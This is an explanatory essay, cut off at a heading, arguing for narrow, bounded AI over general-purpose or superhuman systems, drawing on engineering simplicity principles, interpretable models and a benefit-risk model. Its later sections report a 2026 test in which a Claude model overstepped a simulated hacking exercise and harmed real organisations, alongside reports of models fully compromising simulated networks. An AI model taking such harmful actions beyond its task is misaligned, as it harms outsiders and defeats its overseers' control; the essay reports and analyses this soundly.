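# Avoiding human-level and superhuman AI where it is not needed: the case for narrow, bounded and simple systems

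## What the argument claims, and the terms it needs

Some AI researchers and engineers hold that an AI system should have no more intelligence, breadth or independence than its task requires. They therefore oppose building human-level or superhuman systems where less capable ones would be enough. This view combines an old engineering preference for simple machines with a newer worry about machines that people cannot control. Some supporters only want buyers to choose systems more carefully, while others want a halt to the most powerful ones.

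### A hospital's choice

A hospital that wants help reading its scans, for example, can buy a dedicated image reader, or it can give a general-purpose AI agent access to its patient records and use it for the scans and many other tasks.

Agent One, which Farez describes in *Agent One Technical Report* (2026), is an example of the dedicated kind. It has separate modules for mammograms, chest X-rays and brain MRI. Each module looks for abnormalities or measures them, then drafts a report, which a physician must review, edit and sign. The mammogram module drafts an interpretation only for scans it classifies as negative or benign. For every other scan, it issues a fixed text that leaves the interpretation to the radiologist.

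Help of this limited sort can be enough. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and helped the readers spot cancers. Screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

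The general option also exists. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced connections that let clinicians open patient records within ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). By November, health companies were using OpenAI agents that operate record systems and insurers' portals themselves, for jobs such as referrals and prior authorisations, as Landi reported in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (2026).

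The agent can do a wider range of tasks for the hospital, but it also needs wider access to data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that connectors between agents and health records typically open more than any one task requires. An agent that summarises one patient's cardiology history should see only the relevant part of that patient's record. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, meaning that each component gets only the permissions its job requires. Breaches are easy to miss because an agent can open a file and never mention it, so *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examined both what medical agents opened and what they wrote, in 374,000 trials on clinical tasks that did not require patients' identities.

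The evidence on image-reading skill alone is mixed. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a brain-scan reader built from a small language model and nearly a million imaging studies. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 15.9 percentage points on average. When the researchers showed the models normal scans and worded the question as if there were disease at a particular spot, Neuro-VL avoided inventing a serious abnormality 97.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for GPT-5.4.

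GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model, though. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (*Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, 2026) tested the newer GPT-6 Astra, which beat the reference model on medical image understanding, 86.0 to 81.5. It did worse at marking where a finding lies in a 2D image (61.5 to 81.8) and much worse on microscopy and pathology (23.8 to 57.1). Which model is better for a hospital therefore depends on which scans it needs read.

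### Narrow, general-purpose, human-level, superhuman

A *narrow system* does one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. A *general-purpose system* can take on a wide, open-ended range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes one of the fullest cases for restraint in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he argues that the practical difference is predictability. He notes that a chess program may find moves no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. With a general-purpose system, people cannot reliably foresee even the kinds of thing it will do.

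The line between the two is blurry. Neuro-VL holds open-ended conversations and contains a general language model, but it covers only brain imaging. It seems narrow, though less so than a program that only outlines tumours.

*Human-level AI* matches people across most intellectual work. Aguirre points out two problems with the phrase. People differ so much in any given skill that there is no single human level to match. Ability also has many dimensions, so an AI system will be far above people on some while it is still below them on others. The phrase is still useful as a rough marker, as long as nobody expects AI to reach human level on a particular day.

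*Superhuman AI* clearly exceeds the best people at some range of tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is *narrowly superhuman* because it does so only at Go. A system that did so at most intellectual work would be *generally superhuman*. People often confuse the two, but an objection to generally superhuman AI does not apply to AlphaGo, which Aguirre is happy to keep. His "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence) would perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. No single person can do that. It is closer to what a large group of top experts could do together, so full AGI counts as generally superhuman. Other writers set a much lower bar and use AGI for AI that matches people at most cognitive work, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

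An *agent* pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, whereas *tool AI* informs or assists people who make the decisions themselves. Agent One is a tool by this definition, despite its name. A *bounded system* is one that its makers or users have deliberately limited in breadth, intelligence, independence or permissions. *Excess capability* is any ability beyond what the assigned task requires, such as a scan reader's ability to send email. A *composite system* combines several limited components to do broader work.

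### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without a person deciding each step. *Generality* is the breadth of what it can do, and *intelligence* is how well it performs cognitive tasks. He argues that danger is concentrated where all three are high, and in early 2025 he found that combination only in human beings.

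Systems with only one of the three properties are the least troublesome. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives as examples an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and AlphaGo (intelligent). Systems with two of the properties have wider uses and need much more care. For now, Aguirre wants nobody to build systems that have all three at or above the level of top experts.

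The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society, adopted the scheme. It reprints his diagram and groups several lines of safety research by the property each would limit. The first three examples below come from the Consensus.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
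| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
| Robotic lawnmower | High | Low | Low |
| Future self-driving car, better than any human driver | High | Low | High |
| General-purpose agent of late 2026 | Depends on its permissions | High | High at many tasks, poor at some |

The last row is the hardest to fill in because autonomy depends only partly on the model. If a hospital lets a model answer questions about a chart, the model is a tool, but the same model becomes an agent if the hospital gives it a login and a list of tasks. This helps anyone who wants bounded systems, because users can reduce autonomy without waiting for a developer to build anything new, though they can also increase it again in an afternoon.

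The Consensus rates the risk from self-driving cars as negligible, even though they can kill people, because its scheme is about loss of control. In that scenario, AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, and a machine that can only drive is unlikely to cause this. The risks of accidents and deliberate misuse follow a different pattern. A system with little autonomy could still help somebody design a chemical weapon, a danger that Keep The Future Human concedes even for tool AI. The chapter compares such tools to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but in a different way from a pet tiger.

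### Five premises

The case for restraint comes down to five claims:

1. Excess capability adds risk.
2. Bounded systems suffice for most of what people want from AI.
3. Developers can build such systems, and they and their customers can keep them bounded.
4. People can do much of the work that remains.
5. Developers can hold back from more powerful systems, at an acceptable cost.

Aguirre comes close to asserting all of them, though with more confidence in some than in others.

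The argument depends largely on the claim about risk. Without it, the hospital might still prefer the dedicated reader because it costs less or does better on brain scans, but it would have no safety reason to do so, and there would be no case for slowing down anyone who wanted to build a more capable system.

Suppose instead that the risk is real but bounded systems can do only a small part of what people hope for. Avoiding the risk then means giving up something valuable, and the argument becomes an ordinary trade-off that could favour either side. Keep The Future Human expects the loss to be small because it holds that tools can deliver almost everything people want. Human labour can fill some of the gap. The chapter remarks that physics does not need an artificial nuclear physicist because "we have those!" If people cannot fill the gap, perhaps because the work is too difficult or there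 is too much of it, bounded systems must do nearly all of it themselves or the benefits are lost.

A failure to keep systems bounded would be more awkward, because it could happen without anyone deciding on it. A hospital might buy a scan reader, connect it to the appointment system, then to the records, then to email, and end up with the general-purpose agent it had decided not to buy. Composite systems raise a similar doubt, since a system may be unlimited even if each of its parts is limited. Keep The Future Human asks for a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields supply such numbers, but the chapter treats them as an ambition for AI systems of any size. It answers the question of whether society can manage powerful tools at all with "a clear...maybe".

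If one developer holds back and its rivals do not, the stronger system gets built anyway and the careful developer loses its place in the market. The argument would then still be good advice to buyers, but it would fail as a plan for the industry unless governments imposed limits on everyone, as Aguirre proposes. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "acceptable". Keep The Future Human admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this a real drawback.

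### Three conclusions of different strength

People can accept much of this and still reach different conclusions. The mildest is *do not use general AI where less will do*. It assumes only that excess capability adds some risk and that a bounded product exists for the job. A hospital can act on it alone and immediately, since it requires no agreement among companies. It also requires no opinion about superintelligence, so a person could follow it while hoping that someone builds a generally superhuman system next year.

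*Do not build generally superhuman AI yet* requires far more, because all five premises must hold for as long as the wait lasts. Aguirre concludes that humanity may one day choose to build such systems, but only once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. His main reason is that humanity can still get the benefits later if it waits, but may lose everything if it rushes. Keep The Future Human says that "almost everyone" would still get the rewards after a wait, but a critic will ask about the exceptions, such as patients who die in the meantime.

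The strongest conclusion is that such a system should never be built. The asymmetry does not support this, since the appeal of waiting is that it keeps open the option of building later. Ruling it out forever would need a reason that always holds, such as that no future science could make the system controllable, or that it would be wrong to hand the future to a different kind of mind even if doing so were safe. Aguirre's talk of a "replacement species" is closer to the second reason, although he does not say "never".

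Human-level AI falls mostly under the mildest conclusion. Aguirre would accept general systems at human level, as long as people stay in control of them. The two stronger conclusions are about generally superhuman AI.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

General-purpose agents now operate browsers and whole computers for their users, and AI companies use their own models throughout their work, including to develop the next ones. The models' abilities are uneven, but very strong in some areas. In tests of 34 visual abilities by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored well above the human reference on mathematical problems posed in pictures (92.5 to 78.7) and level with it on two-dimensional spatial puzzles. It also beat a dedicated model at detecting objects (89.1 to 78.4), a task on which specialized models led until recently, but was still far behind at locating things in satellite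 images (26.4 to 75.5).

When Aguirre drew up his grades of AI in March 2025, his only candidate for a general system at expert level was OpenAI's o3 with extra tools, and he said only that it was "possibly" at that level in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. Today's leading systems are well past o3. People can still argue about whether these systems count as human-level across the board, and may never settle it, given the problems with that phrase. But there is now little point in debating whether human-level systems are possible. The open questions are where people should use them, when a bounded system such as a scan reader would be enough, and how much further developers should go.

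## The engineering rule of keeping systems simple

Engineers preferred machines that do no more than their job long before the debate about human-level AI. They developed this preference while building aircraft, operating systems and programming languages. Large neural networks differ from those systems, and some of the engineers' reasons apply to them better than others.

### Where the rule comes from

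Aircraft engineers know the rule as KISS, for "keep it simple, stupid". People usually credit the phrase to Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret aircraft workshop. His colleague Ben Rich quotes him in *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* calling it "our constant reminder". In a popular story, Johnson handed his engineers a few tools and told them that an average mechanic had to be able to repair their jet in combat with only those. The rule told engineers to leave out whatever complexity the job did not demand, but it still allowed for ambitious aircraft. Johnson also designed the SR-71 Blackbird, which flew at more than three times the speed of sound and needed its own special fuel, paint and wiring.

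The computer scientist Tony Hoare learned the same lesson from a failure. In the 1960s he was responsible for a large suite of software for the Elliott 503 computer, and his company had to abandon the software after more than thirty person-years of programming. The new compiler, which translates a programmer's text into machine instructions, handled two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the existing version. Hoare recovered by assigning small teams to features that would take at most three months, and by allowing only what he understood himself.

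Hoare's Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1980), drew the general conclusion that a designer can make a program so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. He thought the simple way was far more difficult, partly because it requires people to accept limited objectives. He also noted that designers can always add a missing feature later, but can never remove one they included before they understood it. Aguirre gives much the same reason for waiting to build generally superhuman AI.

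Hoare urged the committees behind the programming languages PL/I and Ada to simplify them, without success. He came to see PL/I as "doomed to success" because it had so much money behind it. He claimed only that money could not buy reliability. Buyers often accept unreliable products, so a system's simplicity has never been a good guide to whether it will sell.

Security engineers have the most precise version of this rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how a computer with many users can stop them from reading or changing what they should not. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles. One of them, *economy of mechanism*, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. This matters especially for security because ordinary use does not reveal security flaws. Users notice when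 a program prints the wrong total, but a flaw that lets intruders in can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Engineers therefore have to find such flaws by inspecting the design, sometimes line by line, and they can do that only if it is small.

The same list includes *least privilege*, a rule that a hospital breaks when it lets an agent summarising one patient's record open every patient's record. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that tight permissions limit the damage from an accident or error and reduce the number of ways in which privileged programs can interact. They add that investigators have fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong.

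A less famous principle on the list, *least common mechanism*, is that designers should minimise the machinery that many users share and depend on. Information can leak from one user to another through any shared part, and that part has to satisfy everyone. A single general-purpose AI model that serves hundreds of millions of people is an extreme example of such shared machinery.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as lessons from experience. Nobody had a complete method for keeping flaws out of a large general-purpose system, and penetration exercises on many such systems had all succeeded.

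### Why simplicity helps

Simple systems are easier to test, partly because they have fewer possible configurations. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, and a patient tester can try them all. With thirty settings, there are more than a billion. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and any pair might behave in a way that neither component does alone. Each extra service or permission also gives an attacker something else to try.

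The remaining benefit concerns specifications, exact statements of what a system should do. Hoare regarded an unclear specification as one of the surest signs of a faulty program. He also retold an example that Alan Turing gave in 1950. Someone checking a long addition that shows only the final answer has to do it in one sitting. If the carried digits are written in, the checker can take one column at a time, and several people can share the work. Turing wanted programmers to make programs checkable in the same way, by supplying small claims about the program that a reader could check separately.

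A simple system can still be wrong. The rule list for predicting crime that appears below is very simple, and it errs about a third of the time. But simplicity makes such errors easier to find. Later security writers still use *economy of mechanism* in this sense. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* notes that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

### Three things people call simple

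People may call a system simple because it has few internal parts, offers its users few services, or has little intelligence. These properties often go together in traditional machines, but software can easily have one without the others.

| System | Internal parts | Services offered | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list for predicting arrests | Few | One | Little |
| Office software suite | Many | Many | Little |
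| AlphaGo | Many | One | High, at Go only |
| General-purpose agent of late 2026 | Many | Many | High at many tasks |

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) classify systems by the services they offer. A system is general if outsiders can ask it to perform many tasks, and specialised if it offers only a few well-specified ones. By this definition, a content recommender can be specialised even if it has trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns). They compare such a recommender to a large organisation that needs accountants, sales staff and a personnel department to deliver one very specific thing to its customers.

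To count services, they suggest listing the functions that a system's programming interface offers, though they admit that this is not fully rigorous. A chatbot's interface may have a single function, which takes in text and returns text, but users can ask it for a poem, a diagnosis or a computer program. Counting functions would therefore rank the chatbot as more specialised than a pocket calculator. A sensible count has to cover the tasks that people can get done through the interface, and a chatbot has too many of these to list in full.

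Aguirre classifies systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with few services is low in generality, but his scheme does not consider how many internal parts it has. Hoare and the security engineers mostly used simplicity to mean having few internal parts.

### The argument from modules

The main engineering argument in *A case for specialisation* concerns how programmers manage large systems. They divide a system into modules, each with a defined job and a defined way for other modules to call on it. They also keep each part of a problem in its own part of the code, a related practice called *separation of concerns*, so that a programmer can change one part without having to understand the others. A team can then build and stress-test each module independently, and sometimes prove it correct.

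The paper's example is SHA-256, a hash function that turns any file into a 256-bit fingerprint and does nothing else. Because the job is so narrow, cryptographers have been able to study the function thoroughly for decades, and nearly all complex modern software now relies on it. SHA-256 is also an exception to the principle of least common mechanism. An enormous number of people share it, but it is small and exactly specified, so any of them can examine it or pay someone else to. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with Microsoft's connected cloud services. They argue that after intruders got into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service in 2023, customers who used only some of those services may also have been at risk.

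Modules also make least privilege practical, because engineers who know exactly what a module is for can work out what it needs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think that an AI model in use should typically get its input data and some computing hardware, with no access to the internet, the file system, the webcam or the keyboard. However, agents that operate a whole computer for their users need most of that access to work. Even a module with tight permissions can still do harm if the parts around it act on its output without checking it.

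The sociologist Georges Friedmann criticised specialised assembly-line labour as "work in crumbs", and later researchers linked very specialised jobs to boredom and disengagement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept these criticisms of specialisation but argue that they do not apply to algorithms, which have no mental health to damage. Their argument assumes that algorithms are not moral patients, meaning beings whose interests others have a duty to protect. Someone who suspects that AI systems have interests would need more persuading, though it is hard to see why having only one job would make such a system worse off.

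Overspecialised machines have a different problem. They stop working outside the conditions their designers expected, and their owners might suffer as a result. The paper calls such overspecialisation *hypertelia*, a biological term for organs that have outgrown their function, such as antlers too heavy for the deer.

The best argument against specialisation is a statistical result called Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more unrelated quantities from noisy data, a method that combines information across all of them has a lower total expected squared error than estimating each one separately, whatever the true values are. This suggests that a system should learn from all kinds of data at once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that pooling may take much more computation, and that private or malicious data in one place can then affect everything (whether larger models are easier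 to attack in general is a separate dispute). A simpler reply is that Stein's paradox concerns the data a system learns from, and a developer can train a model on very broad data and still sell a product that does one thing.

Specifying what a system should do is a more serious difficulty. Programmers can state exactly what SHA-256 should return for any input, but nobody can define a good translation, a well-drafted email or a sensible recommendation that precisely. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede this. Some tasks, they say, may be so complicated that defining success would take perhaps more than a million lines of code. On others, such as moderating hate speech, people disagree about what success would be. They propose specifying who decides and how, as a legal system does when it sets procedures for sentencing instead of fixing the right punishment for every offender. One project, WeBuildAI,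 lets donors, recipients and volunteers vote on how software allocates donated food. Voting may be a fair way to settle disputes, but it doesn't give engineers an exact specification, like the one for SHA-256, to test a module against.

### Simple models for high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts and hospitals should prefer models simple enough for people to understand how they work. Many developers instead keep an opaque model, or black box, and add a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, users would not need the original.

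Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, wanted to know whether a transparent model could do as well. They wrote an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

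error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, for example, CORELS adds another rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search also yields a proof that no list built from the same candidate rules scores better on the training data.

CORELS produced a list of three rules from Broward County, Florida, records. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

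To compare this approach with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested a rule list on each part after learning it from the other nine. They treated a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. On average, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The results had a standard deviation of almost two points across the tests, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

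The tie is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about complexity, because Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. Two other results are more direct evidence. The rule lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on both the arrest data and records of police stop-and-frisk searches in New York. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and their most accurate models were simple.

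A short list also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, with 130 entries, and about 3% with three. A judge can also see at a glance that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out as well, and many judges may not know. These advantages don't make the list a good basis for jailing people. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only predict, and don't account for how harmful each kind of mistake is.

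Statisticians attribute ties like this one to noisy outcomes. Whether a person is arrested in the next two years depends partly on luck and on facts that no questionnaire records. When outcomes are that noisy, many quite different models end up about equally accurate. Researchers call these models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Noise tends to make the set larger, and a larger set is more likely to contain a simple model.

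By the same reasoning, simple models will probably fail at tasks such as recognising a cat in a photograph. People almost always agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, so there is little noise, and no short list of rules about individual pixels will find the cat. Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of past offences. She grants that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. One good reason to want this is that, in one study, a network that read X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the X-ray machine, not the patient's anatomy.

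For scans and photographs, the realistic choice is between narrower and broader neural networks. The specialised brain-scan reader that beat GPT-5.4 is itself a neural network. Rule lists are even less practical for language, because a translator or a drafting assistant has to handle whatever people write about. Rudin said in 2018 that she had yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her examples came mainly from criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where much of the data fits in a table. Her case is convincing in those areas, and it supports her proposal to bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

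### Driving, a narrow job that needs broad knowledge

Driving looks like a good candidate for a simple machine. The car offers one service, mainly by steering, accelerating and braking. The Singapore Consensus accordingly lists even a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver as low in generality.

A driver has to understand much more than how to handle a vehicle. A ball rolls into the street, and a child may be about to follow it. A police officer waves traffic through a red light. A mattress starts to slide off the truck in front, or a handwritten sign warns that the bridge ahead is out. To respond well, the driver has to know something about children, police officers, badly tied loads and written English. Designers cannot list all such situations in advance, because almost anything that happens in a town can happen on its roads.

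A developer can reduce what a system has to handle by simplifying its surroundings. A driverless metro train needs far less knowledge than a driverless car because tunnels, fences and platform doors keep most unexpected obstacles off the track. A garden fence helps a robotic lawnmower in the same way, and a slow shuttle on a fixed route falls between the train and the car.

A car that has to go anywhere must itself know about things like children, police officers and handwriting. Developers may be tempted to supply this knowledge by starting from a general-purpose model that has already learned it. The same model can probably also write essays and computer code, an excess capability that comes with the broad knowledge driving does need. The rule that a system should have no more capability than its task requires still applies to driving, but it permits much more capability than the phrase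 "self-driving car" suggests.

### What carries over to large neural networks

Having few internal parts is the kind of simplicity that applies least well to neural networks. Engineers don't give each parameter a job, as they do with modules, and the line-by-line inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended is impossible with billions of parameters. A smaller network costs less and may be easier to study, but even a small one is far too large to read.

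The principle of low intelligence applies here mainly as a reason to avoid neural networks altogether. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments should try a short list of rules before buying a more intelligent system. But for driving, translation or reading scans, a less intelligent system usually just performs worse, and a car that drives worse is more dangerous.

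Of the ways to keep a system simple, offering few services applies best to AI. A developer can put a very large network behind an interface that accepts a brain scan and returns a draft report, and give it no other permissions, so testers have one job to examine. Researchers could run the Swedish mammography trial because the AI had a single, well-defined role. No one trial could cover everything people do with a general-purpose agent.

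Ordinary software around a neural network enforces limits on what the network may do, and that software can be simple. Saltzer and Schroeder thought simplicity, which they called economy of mechanism, mattered most for protection mechanisms, the parts of a system that decide who may do what. Engineers can read a few hundred lines of code that determine which files a network may open, which they cannot do with a trillion parameters. However, the network keeps its underlying abilities, so the limit lasts only until the code fails or somebody loosens the permissions.

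## Why more capability than a task needs can add risk

A general-purpose model keeps its other abilities when a hospital uses it only to draft scan reports. The case for restraint assumes that those abilities can do harm even though the job never requires them. That seems right for some systems and some kinds of risk, but it is not always true.

### A simple model of benefit and risk

Let c stand for a system's capability, B(c) for the benefit of using it on one task, and R(c) for the harm people should expect from it. Suppose that benefit rises until capability reaches n, the level the task needs, and then stays flat, while risk keeps rising. For any c above n,

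B(c) − R(c) = B(n) − R(c) < B(n) − R(n)

so a system at level n always beats a more capable one.

The numbers in this table are invented. Capability (c) runs from 0 to 10, and the task needs 6. Each point of capability up to 6 adds 10 units of benefit, and risk is c²/2. In the last column, benefit keeps rising past 6.

| Capability | Benefit | Risk | Net value | Net value if benefit keeps rising |
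|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 4.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 60 | 18 | 42 | 42 |
| 8 | 60 | 32 | 28 | 48 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

If benefit stops rising once a system can do the task, the best capability level is 6, exactly what the task needs. If risk then doubles to c², the best level drops to 5, which has a net value of 25 compared with 24 at level 6, because moving from 5 to 6 adds 11 to risk but only 10 to benefit.

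The model shows the direction of the effect but not its size. If risk were a thousandth as large, moving from 6 to 8 would lose 0.014 units out of 60, and a hospital that could save a little money by buying the more capable system should buy it. Anyone using this argument against a particular product therefore needs some idea of how steeply risk rises with capability.

### Where the model fails

For some tasks, the benefit of more capability never levels off, or levels off only beyond the reach of existing systems. For example, a more capable system for finding medicines finds more of them. In the last column of the table, which shows this case, the best choice is the most capable system available, even though its risk is nearly three times that of the system at level 6. Copying figures from invoices is at the other extreme, because a program that already copies them all correctly cannot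 improve. Reading mammograms is somewhere in between, since the benefit presumably levels off once the system finds every cancer visible in the image.

Risk may also fall as systems improve. A scan reader that misses tumours, for example, becomes safer as it gets more accurate. But errors at the task stop falling once a system has all the capability the task needs, which limits this objection. Beyond that point, extra capability reduces risk only if it helps in some other way, such as by letting the system recognise a request from a criminal. If extra capability did reduce risk at level 8 to 10, the net value there would be 50 and the model's conclusion would be wrong.

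Whether more capability adds risk may depend on the type of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and extra computation brings the system closer to it. They expect agents trained by current methods to become less safe as computing power grows.

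Capability may also come only in large steps. If the only systems for sale are at levels 3 and 8, a buyer should take level 8 (28 units) over level 3 (25.5), although it far exceeds the need. A similar jump happened in 2026. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its easy challenges rose from 14% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. A customer who switched to Astra because Sol was slightly too weak at ordinary programming also got a model better at finding and exploiting flaws. The customer could still limit what Astra had access to, which is often easier than finding a model of exactly the right strength.

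The model also assumes that one person weighs both curves. A hospital gets the benefit of a broad agent, but if a criminal uses the same AI system elsewhere, the victims are other people. Buyers who consider only their own risk will choose too much capability, even if their calculations are correct.

### A wider search for ways to reach a goal

A system that pursues a goal compares possible plans and picks the one that scores best. Its designers can never state the goal perfectly, so a few harmful plans will also score well. A weak system rarely finds them. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 10,000 is of this kind. A system that considers ten plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding at least one. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is nearly certain. Bengio and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide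 once people try hard to maximise it. More computing power can turn a small ambiguity in the instructions into a large departure from what people wanted.

In a 2026 test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disabled its safeguards against hacking for the test, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, including their "willingness to take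 harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

Giving a general system a narrow task does not necessarily make it safe. Mythos 5 had a narrow task but could look for solutions anywhere it could reach. A program that could only probe the simulated network would have stayed inside it. Mythos 5 would also have stayed inside without internet access, which AISI no longer provides by default.

Incidents like these are rare in Claude's work as a whole. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during misconfigured tests, and nothing else as severe. The search did not cover AISI's test, and only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, so in most of the others the model had little chance to harm anyone outside. The search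 is reassuring about ordinary use but a poor guide to what a capable model does when it has a difficult goal and an open internet connection. AISI's nine runs in 43 are more relevant to that situation, though the sample is small.

### Dangerous skills that come with general ones

Customers mostly want models that can program, plan and keep going when something fails, and hackers need the same abilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes from general improvements in autonomy and programming rather than from explicit training. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that AISI judges the gains are not confined to one family of models, as one would expect if they came from general progress.

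AI cyber capabilities have improved very fast. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network. The 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours, and Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months working with a security firm to build Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger controls and no planted way in.

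AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

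These runs had no human defenders trying to stop the attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do under favourable conditions, but not what a member of the public could get them to do or how they would fare against a security team that was watching.

It also leaves open how much of the skill came from general training. AISI formed its view about by-products when it tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model, and OpenAI may have trained Astra specifically on security work. To settle the question, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with security material and one without, and test both on Zero Energy.

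The skills are also hard to separate once a model has them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. In effect, Anthropic is applying the rule of no more capability than necessary to each request.

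Safeguards of this kind inconvenience people who mean no harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, acknowledges that the filters will continue to block some benign requests. An ability that one customer does not need may also be essential to another. Mozilla, for example, uses Mythos to find flaws in its Firefox browser before attackers do.

### Easier misuse

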